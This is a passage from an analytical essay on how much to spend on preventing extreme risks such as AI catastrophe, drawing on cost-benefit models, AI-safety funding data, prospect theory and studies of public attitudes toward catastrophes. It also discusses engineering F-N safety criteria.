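Using less cautious official figures improves the ratio by a factor of 2.5. The size of the cut in risk is disputed, and a different estimate of it could plausibly change the ratio by far more. If the package had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, it would cost more than it was worth on either set of official figures. Shulman and Thornley also check the result against a rule of thumb for medical spending, $100,000 for each year of healthy life. By that rule, the package is worth about $412 billion, barely more than its cost.

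Very little of this money is for AI. Of the $319.6 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion is for pandemic measures and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures also have a separate justification, based on how often pandemics have happened rather than on a forecast of an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures' yearly cost. Nobody can make the same argument for the AI measures, because there has been no AI disaster. But at the lowest official value of life and the highest discount rate, $10 billion of AI work pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

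To show how large the danger is, Shulman and Thornley combine Toby Ord's estimates of the risk of three events in the next century: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. On these figures, an American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1 per cent, which they describe as about 10 times the risk of dying in a car accident. Their figure of 41,000 road deaths a year implies a ratio closer to eight. The road risk is based on counted deaths, while the catastrophe risk is based on judgements whose reliability is disputed. The calculation also assumes that an existential catastrophe from AI would kill most people, although a permanent loss of human control might not.

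Shulman and Thornley chose cost-benefit analysis partly for political reasons. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to impose extreme costs on people today for tiny cuts in risk, and voters would reject it. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens are willing to pay, so it rarely justifies spending much more than is in their interest. But it gives little support to measures such as refuges designed to help survivors rebuild civilisation, because these do little for people alive now. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as present citizens want.

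### Jones's model of spending against extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers sums so large that people would notice the lost income. In an earlier model, in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asked how much extinction risk is acceptable in return for growth. In the new model, Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

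Jones uses Covid-19 as a benchmark. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP when people cut back their activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those it infected. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk of death over the next decade or two. Jones admits that the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount to give up.

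In the model, a typical person has income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, so c = y − x. At the end of a period, which lasts ten years in the baseline, everyone dies with probability δ(x). This probability falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V

where u(c) is welfare from consumption now, V is welfare from the rest of life if humanity survives, and β discounts V to the present. Spending is at its best level when

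u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

In this first-order condition, the left side is the welfare people give up when they move one more dollar from consumption to safety. The right side is the reduction in risk that dollar buys, multiplied by the discounted value of the life it protects. If the right side is larger, society should spend more.

Jones rewrites the condition in terms of s, the share of income that goes to safety:

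s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c)

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The last factor is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, it is about 180. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1 per cent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so on this rough estimate society should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

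The full model needs an assumption about how spending lowers the risk. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1 per cent and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Risk aversion (γ) is 2. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones also changes the inputs one at a time:

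| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% / 2% | 8.3 / 23.2 |
| Removable share of the risk 20% / 80% | 5.9 / 20.8 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% / 80% of the removable risk | 7.2 / 12.5 |
| Value of life $5m / $15m | 8.3 / 20.2 |
| Five / twenty years until the danger arrives | 16.9 / 10.2 |
| Some weight on future people, equal in number to the present population | 29.5 |

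More effective spending does not always raise the best amount to spend. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80 per cent of the removable risk, society can stop earlier because it has already removed most of that risk.

Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs to allow for uncertainty about all of them together. The initial risk, for example, could be anything from 0 to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of runs and zero in 33.1 per cent, with fewer than one run in 50 in between. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, and they do not measure the probability that heavy spending is right. When Jones raised the upper limit on initial risk to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8 per cent.

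Best spending is zero when even the first dollar does more good as consumption. Jones writes the condition approximately as

ξT × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years until the danger arrives. WTP, or willingness to pay, is the expected value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the left side falls to 0.3 and society should spend nothing. Society should also spend nothing if spending is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline.

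The baseline answer of 15.8 per cent is hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones uses. Someone who consumes $56,000 a year would spend about $88,000 over the decade to lower the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. In the introduction, Jones suggests that spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year might be appropriate to avoid the whole 1 per cent risk. The discrepancy appears to arise because ten years of spending lower the risk, but the welfare calculation deducts only one year of lost consumption.

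In the baseline, deducting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the initial risk by ten. The best amount to spend is then zero unless the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. At 5 per cent, the lower of the median estimates in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, it would be about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Spending on this scale can therefore still be justified, but only if the probability of disaster is higher than Jones suggests.

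The two calculations also differ about twentyfold in how much they expect spending to reduce risk. On Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points, whereas Shulman and Thornley expect their package to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculations cover different dangers and measures, but neither figure is based on measurements of what past spending on AI safety achieved. Jones may be too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, because AI safety is a young field and probably still has some cheap measures that nobody has tried.

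### Equal expected deaths have equal value

Like Jones's earlier model, both calculations count a death the same whether it happens alone or with many others. The results support spending far more on extreme risks than a government that ignored those risks would spend, but they do not support prioritizing an extreme risk over a moderate one with the same expected number of deaths.

Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher value for preventing some catastrophic deaths. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have recommended a higher value for preventing cancer deaths than accidental ones, because cancer is a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley think the same applies to deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered plague. This reason depends on how much each victim suffers, so it would apply equally to a moderate risk that killed people slowly.

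The government should spend its next dollar where it prevents the most harm. The $400 billion package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it is expected to save. If a new testing rule for self-driving cars would save lives at $1 million each, the government should adopt that rule first. But if the package cuts the risk by 0.5 points, which is Shulman and Thornley's best estimate, it costs about $440,000 a life and should come first. A large expected loss suggests that there is a lot of harm to prevent, and neglect suggests that nobody has yet taken the cheapest steps, but neither is enough to establish how much harm the next dollar would prevent.

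Measures against extreme risks protect people everywhere, while a testing rule for American roads saves few lives abroad. If we count all 5 billion potential victims, the package would save 5 million lives in expectation, at about $80,000 each. A government that gives some weight to foreigners therefore has more reason to put extreme risks first, and several governments could share the cost.

The method may also undervalue moderate harms, because many of them kill nobody. An analyst can add up the money that fraudsters steal, but it is much harder to price the harm to someone whom a biased screening tool keeps out of work. If an analyst leaves such harms out because they have no agreed price, extreme risks will look more important relative to moderate ones than they are.

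### How neglected is AI safety?

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown quickly. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million by itself in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

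The funding estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's main funders, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of these estimates are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. The totals also include some work on moderate harms. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, which the bulletin expects to give $250 million, covers AI's effects on young people as well as biosecurity.

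Philanthropy is only one source of money. Government funding overtook it around 2023, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, as national institutes in Britain, Canada and elsewhere entered the field. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Developers do safety work too, but outsiders can see little of it. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week at one company is a small sample, and the estimate does not show how much of the work concerned extreme risks.

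These sums are still tiny compared with the amounts in Jones's model. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and the philanthropic total for 2026 is about 0.6 per cent of that. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Spending on AI itself is also far larger. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power.

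By these standards AI safety is neglected, but much less so than in 2020. Shulman and Thornley allowed up to $10 billion over a decade for AI safety and governance, or about $1 billion a year, and Coefficient Giving now expects to commit that much by itself. Their calculation therefore makes a weaker case for more spending on AI safety today than it would have made in 2020, unless the extra money pays for things philanthropists cannot buy, such as government inspectors. The figures also don't show that extreme AI risks get less money than moderate ones. To show that, we would need to estimate, for example, what banks spend on stopping fraud and what regulators and courts spend on discrimination.

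Money may also no longer be the main constraint. Coefficient Giving says that its impact is limited mainly by a shortage of staff time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, an extra grant may go towards higher salaries or sit unspent until someone can be hired, and achieve less than the average grant so far. But the organisation also expects to keep turning down good proposals, so some useful work remains unfunded. Some subjects may also be short of money even if the field as a whole is not. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, gets about 37 times as much attention from researchers as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict.

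Developers could make AI safer by shifting computing power to safety research. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligent AI, and Bengio and colleagues have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capability research, 5 per cent in safety and 45 per cent in serving customers. In the model, the danger lasts for the 18 months it takes to reach AI that outperforms top human experts. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received in that period, and the developer does most of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk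 is lower.

Gan presents these as results for a conditional scenario built on judgements about risk, so they are not evidence that safety work is this effective. The model is more useful for showing what people give up for that work. Taking computing power from customers does not change when each new capability arrives. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will eventually free. If customers can use that power at once, the delay loses a lot of value, and taking computing power from them for extra safety work loses less in the baseline. If they cannot, the developer should slow its capability research as well.

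### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

A government that followed Jones's method for AI might do the same for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and then add up the answers. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows why this can go wrong. Suppose two disasters are certain to happen unless society prevents them, and each would halve future consumption. If risk aversion is 2, society would give up 33 per cent of its consumption, now and in the future, to avert one of them if it were the only threat. If there were two threats, it would give up 40 per cent to avert just one, because the other disaster would leave people poorer, and poorer people suffer more from a further loss.

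But society would give up only 60 per cent to avert both, less than the 80 per cent total of the two separate amounts, because each sacrifice makes the next more painful. Suppose that preventing each disaster costs 35 per cent of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since society would pay 40 per cent. Once it has paid for one, however, it would give up only 33 per cent of what remains to prevent the other, so it should prevent only one.

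A government that starts with the worst disaster and works down the list can miss the best policy. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three disasters, in which preventing the first has by far the largest benefit compared with its cost. If society could prevent only one, it should choose that one. Yet the best policy is to prevent the second and third and leave the first.

These examples concern lost consumption. When disasters kill people, a background threat can have the opposite effect, because someone saved from one disaster may die in another. Jones's model can include other existential risks by lowering β, the weight on the future, which makes preventing an AI catastrophe less valuable. Measures can also overlap. Martin and Pindyck note that work against nuclear terrorism might help prevent bioterrorism, so assessing each separately would miss part of the benefit.

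The problem arises only when projects are large compared with the economy, or when many small ones add up. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $40 billion a year, or 0.13 per cent of American GDP, and current spending on AI safety is far smaller. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is adequate at this scale, but it wouldn't be if a government spent 8 or 16 per cent of GDP on AI. Its citizens would then have noticeably less to live on, and would be willing to pay less for any further reduction in their risk of death, whether from a pandemic or a car accident.

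## Does people's dislike of losses justify putting extreme risks first?

In cost-benefit analysis, a death in a pandemic counts the same as a death on the road. If citizens see the two differently, a government that respects their preferences might have a reason to prevent the pandemic first. Dafoe's third reason for studying risks before opportunities is that many people are loss averse. This doesn't show that they see the two deaths differently, because people can dislike losses without minding whether the losses come one at a time or all at once. Researchers have studied the two attitudes separately and found much more evidence for a dislike of losses than for a special dislike of large accidents.

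### How loss aversion works

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made loss aversion part of a general theory of choice in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Economists usually assume that people judge a gamble by how much they would end up with. In prospect theory, people judge it by how much they would gain or lose from a reference point, which is often what they have now but can also be what they expected to have. A worker who counted on a $5,000 bonus and gets $3,000 may see this as a $2,000 loss.

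Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and fixed sums of money, and fitted a value function to their answers:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −λ × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is the weight of a loss compared with a gain of the same size. Its median among the students was 2.25. They typically wanted a chance to win $202 before they would accept an equal chance of losing $100. The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar gained or lost matter a little less than the one before, an effect called diminishing sensitivity.

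Loss aversion is different from the risk aversion that comes from diminishing marginal welfare. To someone with $50,000 in savings, the next $100 is worth almost as much as the last $100, so diminishing marginal welfare gives hardly any reason to refuse an even bet of $100. Tversky and Kahneman consider the gap between how heavily people weigh losses and gains far too large for diminishing marginal welfare to explain.

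The original measurement used only 25 students, but many researchers have since repeated it. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles. The mean coefficient was 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This means that a loss counts, on average, about twice as much as an equal gain.

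The true figure may be lower. The working-paper version of *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) gives a median of 1.69, lower than the mean, which a few very high estimates raise. It also describes two earlier meta-analyses with results below that mean. Walasek and colleagues fitted the same model to the raw data from 17 articles and got an average of 1.31. Neumann and Böckenholt studied how consumers choose between brands and got 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. They found less loss aversion in unpublished studies than in published ones, as one would expect if researchers who find no effect often don't publish their results.

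It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond money. Of the 185 studies in the meta-analysis, 154 used money as the reward and two used health. About half recruited their participants from universities. The coefficient of 1.955 is therefore good evidence of how people treat modest bets but weak evidence of how they weigh deaths.

### Why loss aversion cancels out between two losses

Suppose a foundation can either prevent a $1 million loss or create a $1 million gain for the same people. If their loss-aversion coefficient is about 2, they would prefer the foundation to prevent the loss unless the gain were raised to roughly $2 million. This supports Dafoe's choice to study risks before opportunities.

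Now suppose the foundation must choose between preventing fraud and preventing a pandemic. Both harms are losses, so λ multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Brown and colleagues note that, for the same reason, researchers cannot estimate λ from gambles that contain only losses.

Other parts of prospect theory do affect this choice. Take a certain loss of 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 100, which have the same expected loss. With the 1992 parameters, the comparison runs as follows:

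1. The certain loss has a value of −λ × 1^0.88, or −λ.
2. A loss of 100 has a value of −λ × 100^0.88, or about −57.5λ. It feels less than 100 times as bad because of diminishing sensitivity.
3. Multiplied by its probability of 0.01, this comes to −0.58λ. The gamble therefore looks better than the certain loss.
4. But people do not weigh outcomes by their true probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman replace the probability p of a loss with a decision weight, w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69). For a probability of 1 per cent, the weight is about 0.040.
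5. Multiplied by this weight, the gamble has a value of about −2.3λ. It now looks more than twice as bad as the certain loss.

The table shows the same calculation for other gambles with an expected loss of 1. A figure above 1 means the gamble looks worse than losing 1 for certain.

| Gamble | With true probabilities | With decision weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of losing 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
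| 10% chance of losing 10 | 0.76 | 1.29 |
| 1% chance of losing 100 | 0.58 | 2.28 |
| One in a million chance of losing a million | 0.19 | 13.8 |

These figures are the same for any value of λ. If people do find the rare large loss worse, it is because they overweight small probabilities strongly enough to outweigh their diminishing sensitivity to the size of a loss.

The last row is also unreliable. Tversky and Kahneman found that their weighting formula fits well for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent, but warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Even at 1 per cent, the students' answers varied with the stakes. They typically considered a 1 per cent chance of losing $200 as bad as a certain loss of $3, which is 1.5 times the expected loss. For a 1 per cent chance of losing $400, the equivalent certain loss was $14, or 3.5 times the expected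 loss.

A government would also find it hard to defend using these weights. If 100 towns each have a 1 per cent chance of flooding this year, on average one will flood. A government that gave each town's risk a weight of 4 per cent would spend on flood defences as if it expected four floods.

Loss aversion could still favour one harm over another if people saw only one of them as a loss. They may be so used to online fraud that a reduction feels like a gain, whereas preventing the first AI catastrophe protects what they already have. The catastrophe would then get about twice the weight. But this is an argument for putting new harms before familiar ones, whatever their size. A new kind of voice-cloning scam would get the same extra weight if the police could stop it before it spread. The argument would also weaken the longtermist case for preventing extinction, since the lives of people who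 never come to exist look more like a missed gain than a loss.

### Should policy take account of loss aversion?

One objection to building people's reference points into policy is that wording can change them. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans unless the government acted. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or to take a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72 per cent chose the certain result. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. The options were the same, but 78 per cent chose the gamble. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, describe a later version by Druckman that mentioned both deaths and lives saved. In that version, 43 per cent chose the certain result, about midway between his results for the two separate wordings.

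A health ministry cannot follow both majorities, and it should not switch programmes because an official wrote "die" instead of "be saved". The experiment shows that people are cautious about gains and take chances with losses. It does not measure λ, but the same objection applies to λ because it also depends on where people draw the line between a gain and a loss.

The opposing view is that losing something really does more harm than failing to gain something of equal value. A family that loses its house has to find somewhere else to live and perhaps move the children to another school, while a family that fails to win a better house can stay where it is. Cost-benefit analysis also already relies on people's preferences, since it bases the value of a statistical life on what they will pay for safety. An analyst who accepts that preference but rejects their dislike of losses needs a reason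 to treat the two differently.

The strongest reply is that analysts can count the cost of moving house directly, without doubling the weight of every loss. This would also separate losses that disrupt people's lives from those that do not, such as a small fall in the price of a share they never planned to sell. The dispute affects how much a government should spend on prevention compared with economic growth. It matters much less for the choice between extreme and moderate risks, because fraud and discrimination also disrupt their victims' lives.

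### Do people dislike one large accident more than many small ones?

An argument for putting extreme risks first would have to rest on catastrophe aversion, a preference for many small accidents over one large accident with the same expected number of deaths. Regulators have long believed that the public feels this way. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated that people seemed to accept much more harm from frequent small accidents than from rare severe ones. Nuclear engineers had drawn the same conclusion from society's apparent tolerance of everyday hazards.

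Rheinberger and Treich define the attitude more precisely. They call one risk more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected number of deaths but the first has a wider spread of possible death tolls. Their example, from the economist Thomas Schelling, is a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has a fatal defect. If they each take a different aircraft, exactly one will die. If they fly together, they have a three in four chance of all surviving and a one in four chance of all dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but flying together is more catastrophic. Schelling thought the family should fly together, because nobody would be left to grieve. By contrast, the American president and vice-president travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

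Rheinberger and Treich reviewed 19 sets of experimental results on risks to life. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, a preference for the more catastrophic risk. Three show catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed.

The simplest experiments asked people directly to compare large accidents with small ones. When Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground, 20 per cent thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. Only 23 per cent would have spent a safety budget on preventing large accidents. Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether to reduce the number of accidents that kill one person or the number that kill 300, and more than 70 per cent chose the accidents that kill one. In Sweden, Carlsson and colleagues found that the public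 preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each. About 40 per cent of public administrators took each side, and the rest were indifferent.

Other experiments asked people to choose between a gamble and deaths that were certain. Fischhoff varied both the number of deaths, from 100 to 100,000, and their probability. In every version, at least 70 per cent of people chose the gamble. Hammerton and colleagues got the opposite result when they asked whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, or let each of the 100 face a 1 per cent chance of death. Of 118 people, 100 approved of the sacrifice. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to let all 100 face the risk.

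Keller and Sarin also asked people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave each islander with a 10 per cent chance of dying. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5 per cent chance and the 50 southerners with a 15 per cent chance. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, which Rheinberger and Treich count as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses give a wider spread of death tolls. But nobody would notice the difference in spread, since the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones. The participants were almost certainly choosing the fairer option. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly.

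Researchers can also estimate how bad people consider an accident with d deaths by fitting the function d^γ. If γ is above 1, each death counts for more in a large accident than in a small one, and if γ is below 1, it counts for less. Rheinberger asked people to choose between road safety policies that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people died in each, and estimated a γ of 0.84. At that value, an accident that kills 100 people is only as bad as 48 accidents that kill one person each.

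There are only three exceptions, but two of them may be especially relevant to AI. Hubert and colleagues found strong catastrophe aversion among 22 senior French administrators, although these officials were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of their own duties. Itaoka and colleagues found it too when they asked people what they would pay to reduce the risk of death from power generation, including from a nuclear accident that could kill thousands. An AI catastrophe is more like a nuclear accident than a car crash, because ordinary people can't control whether it happens and have never experienced anything like it.

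All of this evidence is weaker than the evidence on loss aversion. The choices were hypothetical, and few participants had ever made a real decision about how many strangers would die. Most of the experiments involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they covered accidents that society could absorb. Some also gave the worse outcome a high probability, such as the two-thirds chance in the disease problem. Prospect theory predicts that people will gamble to avoid a loss when the gamble's chance of loss is that high, but will avoid gambling when the chance is very small.

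Rheinberger and Treich cite one question from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that does reach the scale of an extreme AI risk. It compares a one in a million chance that 200 million people die, a 50 per cent chance that 400 die, and the certain death of 200. Each has an expected toll of 200. Sunstein argues that the government should deal with the first problem before the others, because losing two-thirds of the American population would do far more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people. But he worries that it might come last in practice. Rheinberger and Treich list his results as evidence of catastrophe acceptance.

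### Dread, and numbers too large to feel

People give less weight to large accidents partly for reasons that are poor guides to policy. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people were largely insensitive to the number of lives an intervention would save when many more were at risk. They call this psychophysical numbing, and compare it to the way a candle seems bright in a dark room but makes no visible difference in daylight. Another study found that people's fear of an event rises with the death toll only up to about 100 deaths.

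If a government applied Rheinberger's estimate from road accidents to extinction, it would treat 8 billion deaths as about 210 million. Each death would count for less than 3 per cent as much as a death in an accident that kills one person. Few people would accept this on reflection, and an estimate from accidents that kill a handful of people gives them no reason to. Numbing weakens the objection that the public does not want extreme risks to come first, because people who cannot grasp the size of a loss have not really judged it to be less important.

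Other emotions make people fear some disasters more. In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) define a dread risk as a rare event that kills many people at once, such as a terrorist attack or a pandemic. A continuous risk, such as diabetes or car accidents, kills people steadily over a long time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, fear of another disaster led many Americans to drive instead of fly. Driving was more dangerous, so the number of fatal road crashes rose.

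Most psychologists who study such reactions treat them as a bias, but Bodemer and colleagues argue that dread can be rational. Their simplest model has 40 people, split equally among children, young adults, older adults and the elderly. In each period every young adult has one child, everyone moves up an age group, and the elderly die. If a disaster kills five young adults at once, the population falls to 30 within two periods, because the children they would have had are missing too. If a disease kills one young adult in each of five periods, the population also falls to 30, but more slowly. The disaster removes 20 more person-periods of life than the disease. The researchers found the same pattern in a simulation of the American population.

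This result depends on both risks beginning in the same period, which means the victims of the disaster die earlier on average. The timing of real disasters is unpredictable. Suppose one event has a 10 per cent chance each year of killing 100 people, while a disease kills ten people every year. The event's victims then die no earlier, on average, than the disease's victims, and in the simplest model the expected loss of life is the same. The simulations are better evidence for preventing deaths among the young, and for preventing them early, than for fearing large events as such.

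Dread can also lead people to ignore how likely a disaster is, which is called probability neglect. The people in Itaoka's study paid attention to how many would die in a nuclear accident but took little account of its probability. Sunstein argues that this neglect leads rich countries to spend too much on rare disasters, because politicians respond to public fear. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener points to the opposite problem. People judge risks partly by how easily examples come to mind, so they can overlook a disaster that has never happened. Both can be right about different risks. In China, people who lived near a nuclear power plant considered an accident there much more likely after the one at Fukushima in 2011. Public concern about extreme AI risks could similarly be too low before an accident and too high afterwards, so it is an unstable basis for setting priorities.

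Fear is itself unpleasant, which gives a government one legitimate reason to respond to it. The judge Richard Posner used an inflated value of $28 million a life to reflect the horror of human extinction, while the US Environmental Protection Agency later used about $8 million. But a government that counts fear as a harm should reduce it in the cheapest way. Accurate information about a small risk, if it calms people, may do more for them than an expensive measure that slightly reduces the risk.

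### Safety rules that give large accidents extra weight

Although most experiments find no catastrophe aversion, some industrial safety rules have it built in. Regulators of chemical plants and dams often set a maximum frequency for accidents of each size. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives the general form:

P(N ≥ n) ≤ C / n^α

The left side is the yearly probability of an accident that kills at least n people. C sets how strict the limit is, and α is the limit's slope on a graph with logarithmic scales. Engineers call a limit with a slope of 1 risk neutral, because an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. With a slope of 2, such an accident must be a hundred times rarer.

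The Netherlands uses a slope of 2 and a C of 0.001 for each hazardous installation. The table compares this limit with one that has the same C but a slope of 1. The last row extends both limits to an accident far larger than the rules were meant for.

| Deaths in one accident | Most frequent allowed with slope 1 | Most frequent allowed with slope 2 (Dutch limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
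| 100 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in a million years | Once in a billion years |
| 1 million or more | Once in a billion years | Once in a quadrillion years |

Dutch regulators first developed the limit for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to all major hazardous sites, according to Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*. They justify such limits by noting that one large accident can shock a nation, even though many small ones can pass almost unnoticed. The Dutch limit is a reference point that authorities may exceed if they give reasons.

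The Netherlands has tolerated much larger risks from flooding. Jonkman and colleagues calculated how high C would have to be for each flood-prone area to meet a limit with a slope of 2. For the worst area, IJsselmonde near Rotterdam, a preliminary estimate gave 150, which is 150,000 times the figure for a chemical plant. Making a low-lying region safe costs much more than moving a filling station, and people in the Netherlands have little choice about living near water. We therefore can't infer from the industrial limit how much the Dutch would give up to avoid catastrophes in general.

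A slope of 2 also implies enormous costs for large accidents. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing one death. With a slope of 2, each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people counts 1,000 times as much, so the accident counts as a loss of 7 trillion francs. The world's yearly output is less than 100 trillion. Høj recommends estimating the indirect damage of a large accident, such as the loss of a region's hospitals, instead of using the slope as a proxy for it.

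Evans and Verlander (1997) make a more basic objection in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* They argue that such limits are unreasonable and inconsistent even with a slope of 1. They call the limits unreasonable because only the point where a system comes closest to the limit counts, and the rest of its risks are ignored. Høj compares a system that touches the limit at a single accident size with one that touches it at every size. Both are only just acceptable, but the second has 7.5 times as many expected deaths.

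The inconsistency appears when a regulator combines two systems. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example in which each system may have accidents that kill at least n people no more than 1/n times a year. One has an accident that kills 10 people once every ten years, and the other has one that kills 100 people once a century, so each is exactly at its limit. Together they should be exactly at the combined limit of 2/n. But accidents that kill at least 10 people happen 0.11 times a year across the two systems, which is only 55 per cent of the 0.2 that the combined limit allows. A company that owned both could make them considerably more dangerous and still comply.

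Evans and Verlander recommend that regulators minimise expected disutility, which is like expected loss but uses a measure of harm instead of a count of deaths. A regulator who thinks large accidents deserve extra weight can include that weight in the measure, but has to state how large it is and defend it.

A regulator setting such limits for AI would face a worse version of this problem, because it is unclear what would count as an installation. If each model had its own limit, the total risk could grow with every release. Dutch flood experts avoid this by dividing a limit for the whole country among the sites. With their formula, a national allowance shared among 1,000 installations gives exactly the Dutch industrial limit. An AI regulator could likewise divide a national or global allowance among developers, but the limits for very large accidents would be so low that no amount of testing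 could confirm that a developer had met them. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of thousands of valves, but nobody has comparable records of AI systems causing mass deaths.

### Moral reasons to spread deaths out or concentrate them

Even if the public has no clear preference, there might be moral reasons to consider a concentrated loss worse. A simple rule would give special treatment to any outcome bad enough to cross a threshold, but Stefánsson points out that the rule's results depend on how one counts outcomes. If 155 people die in separate road accidents over several months, their deaths look like many small tragedies. But if they all died because the government raised the speed limit, one could count the deaths as a single catastrophe.

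The same ambiguity affects AI. If criminals use one model to commit thousands of frauds, these could count as thousands of moderate harms or as one very large harm from the decision to release the model. A regulator who decides on releases has good reason to add up the frauds. The philosopher Martin Peterson has also proved that aversion to outcomes below such a threshold violates principles of rational choice weaker than those behind expected utility theory. Someone who rejects expected utility theory may therefore still have reason to reject the threshold.

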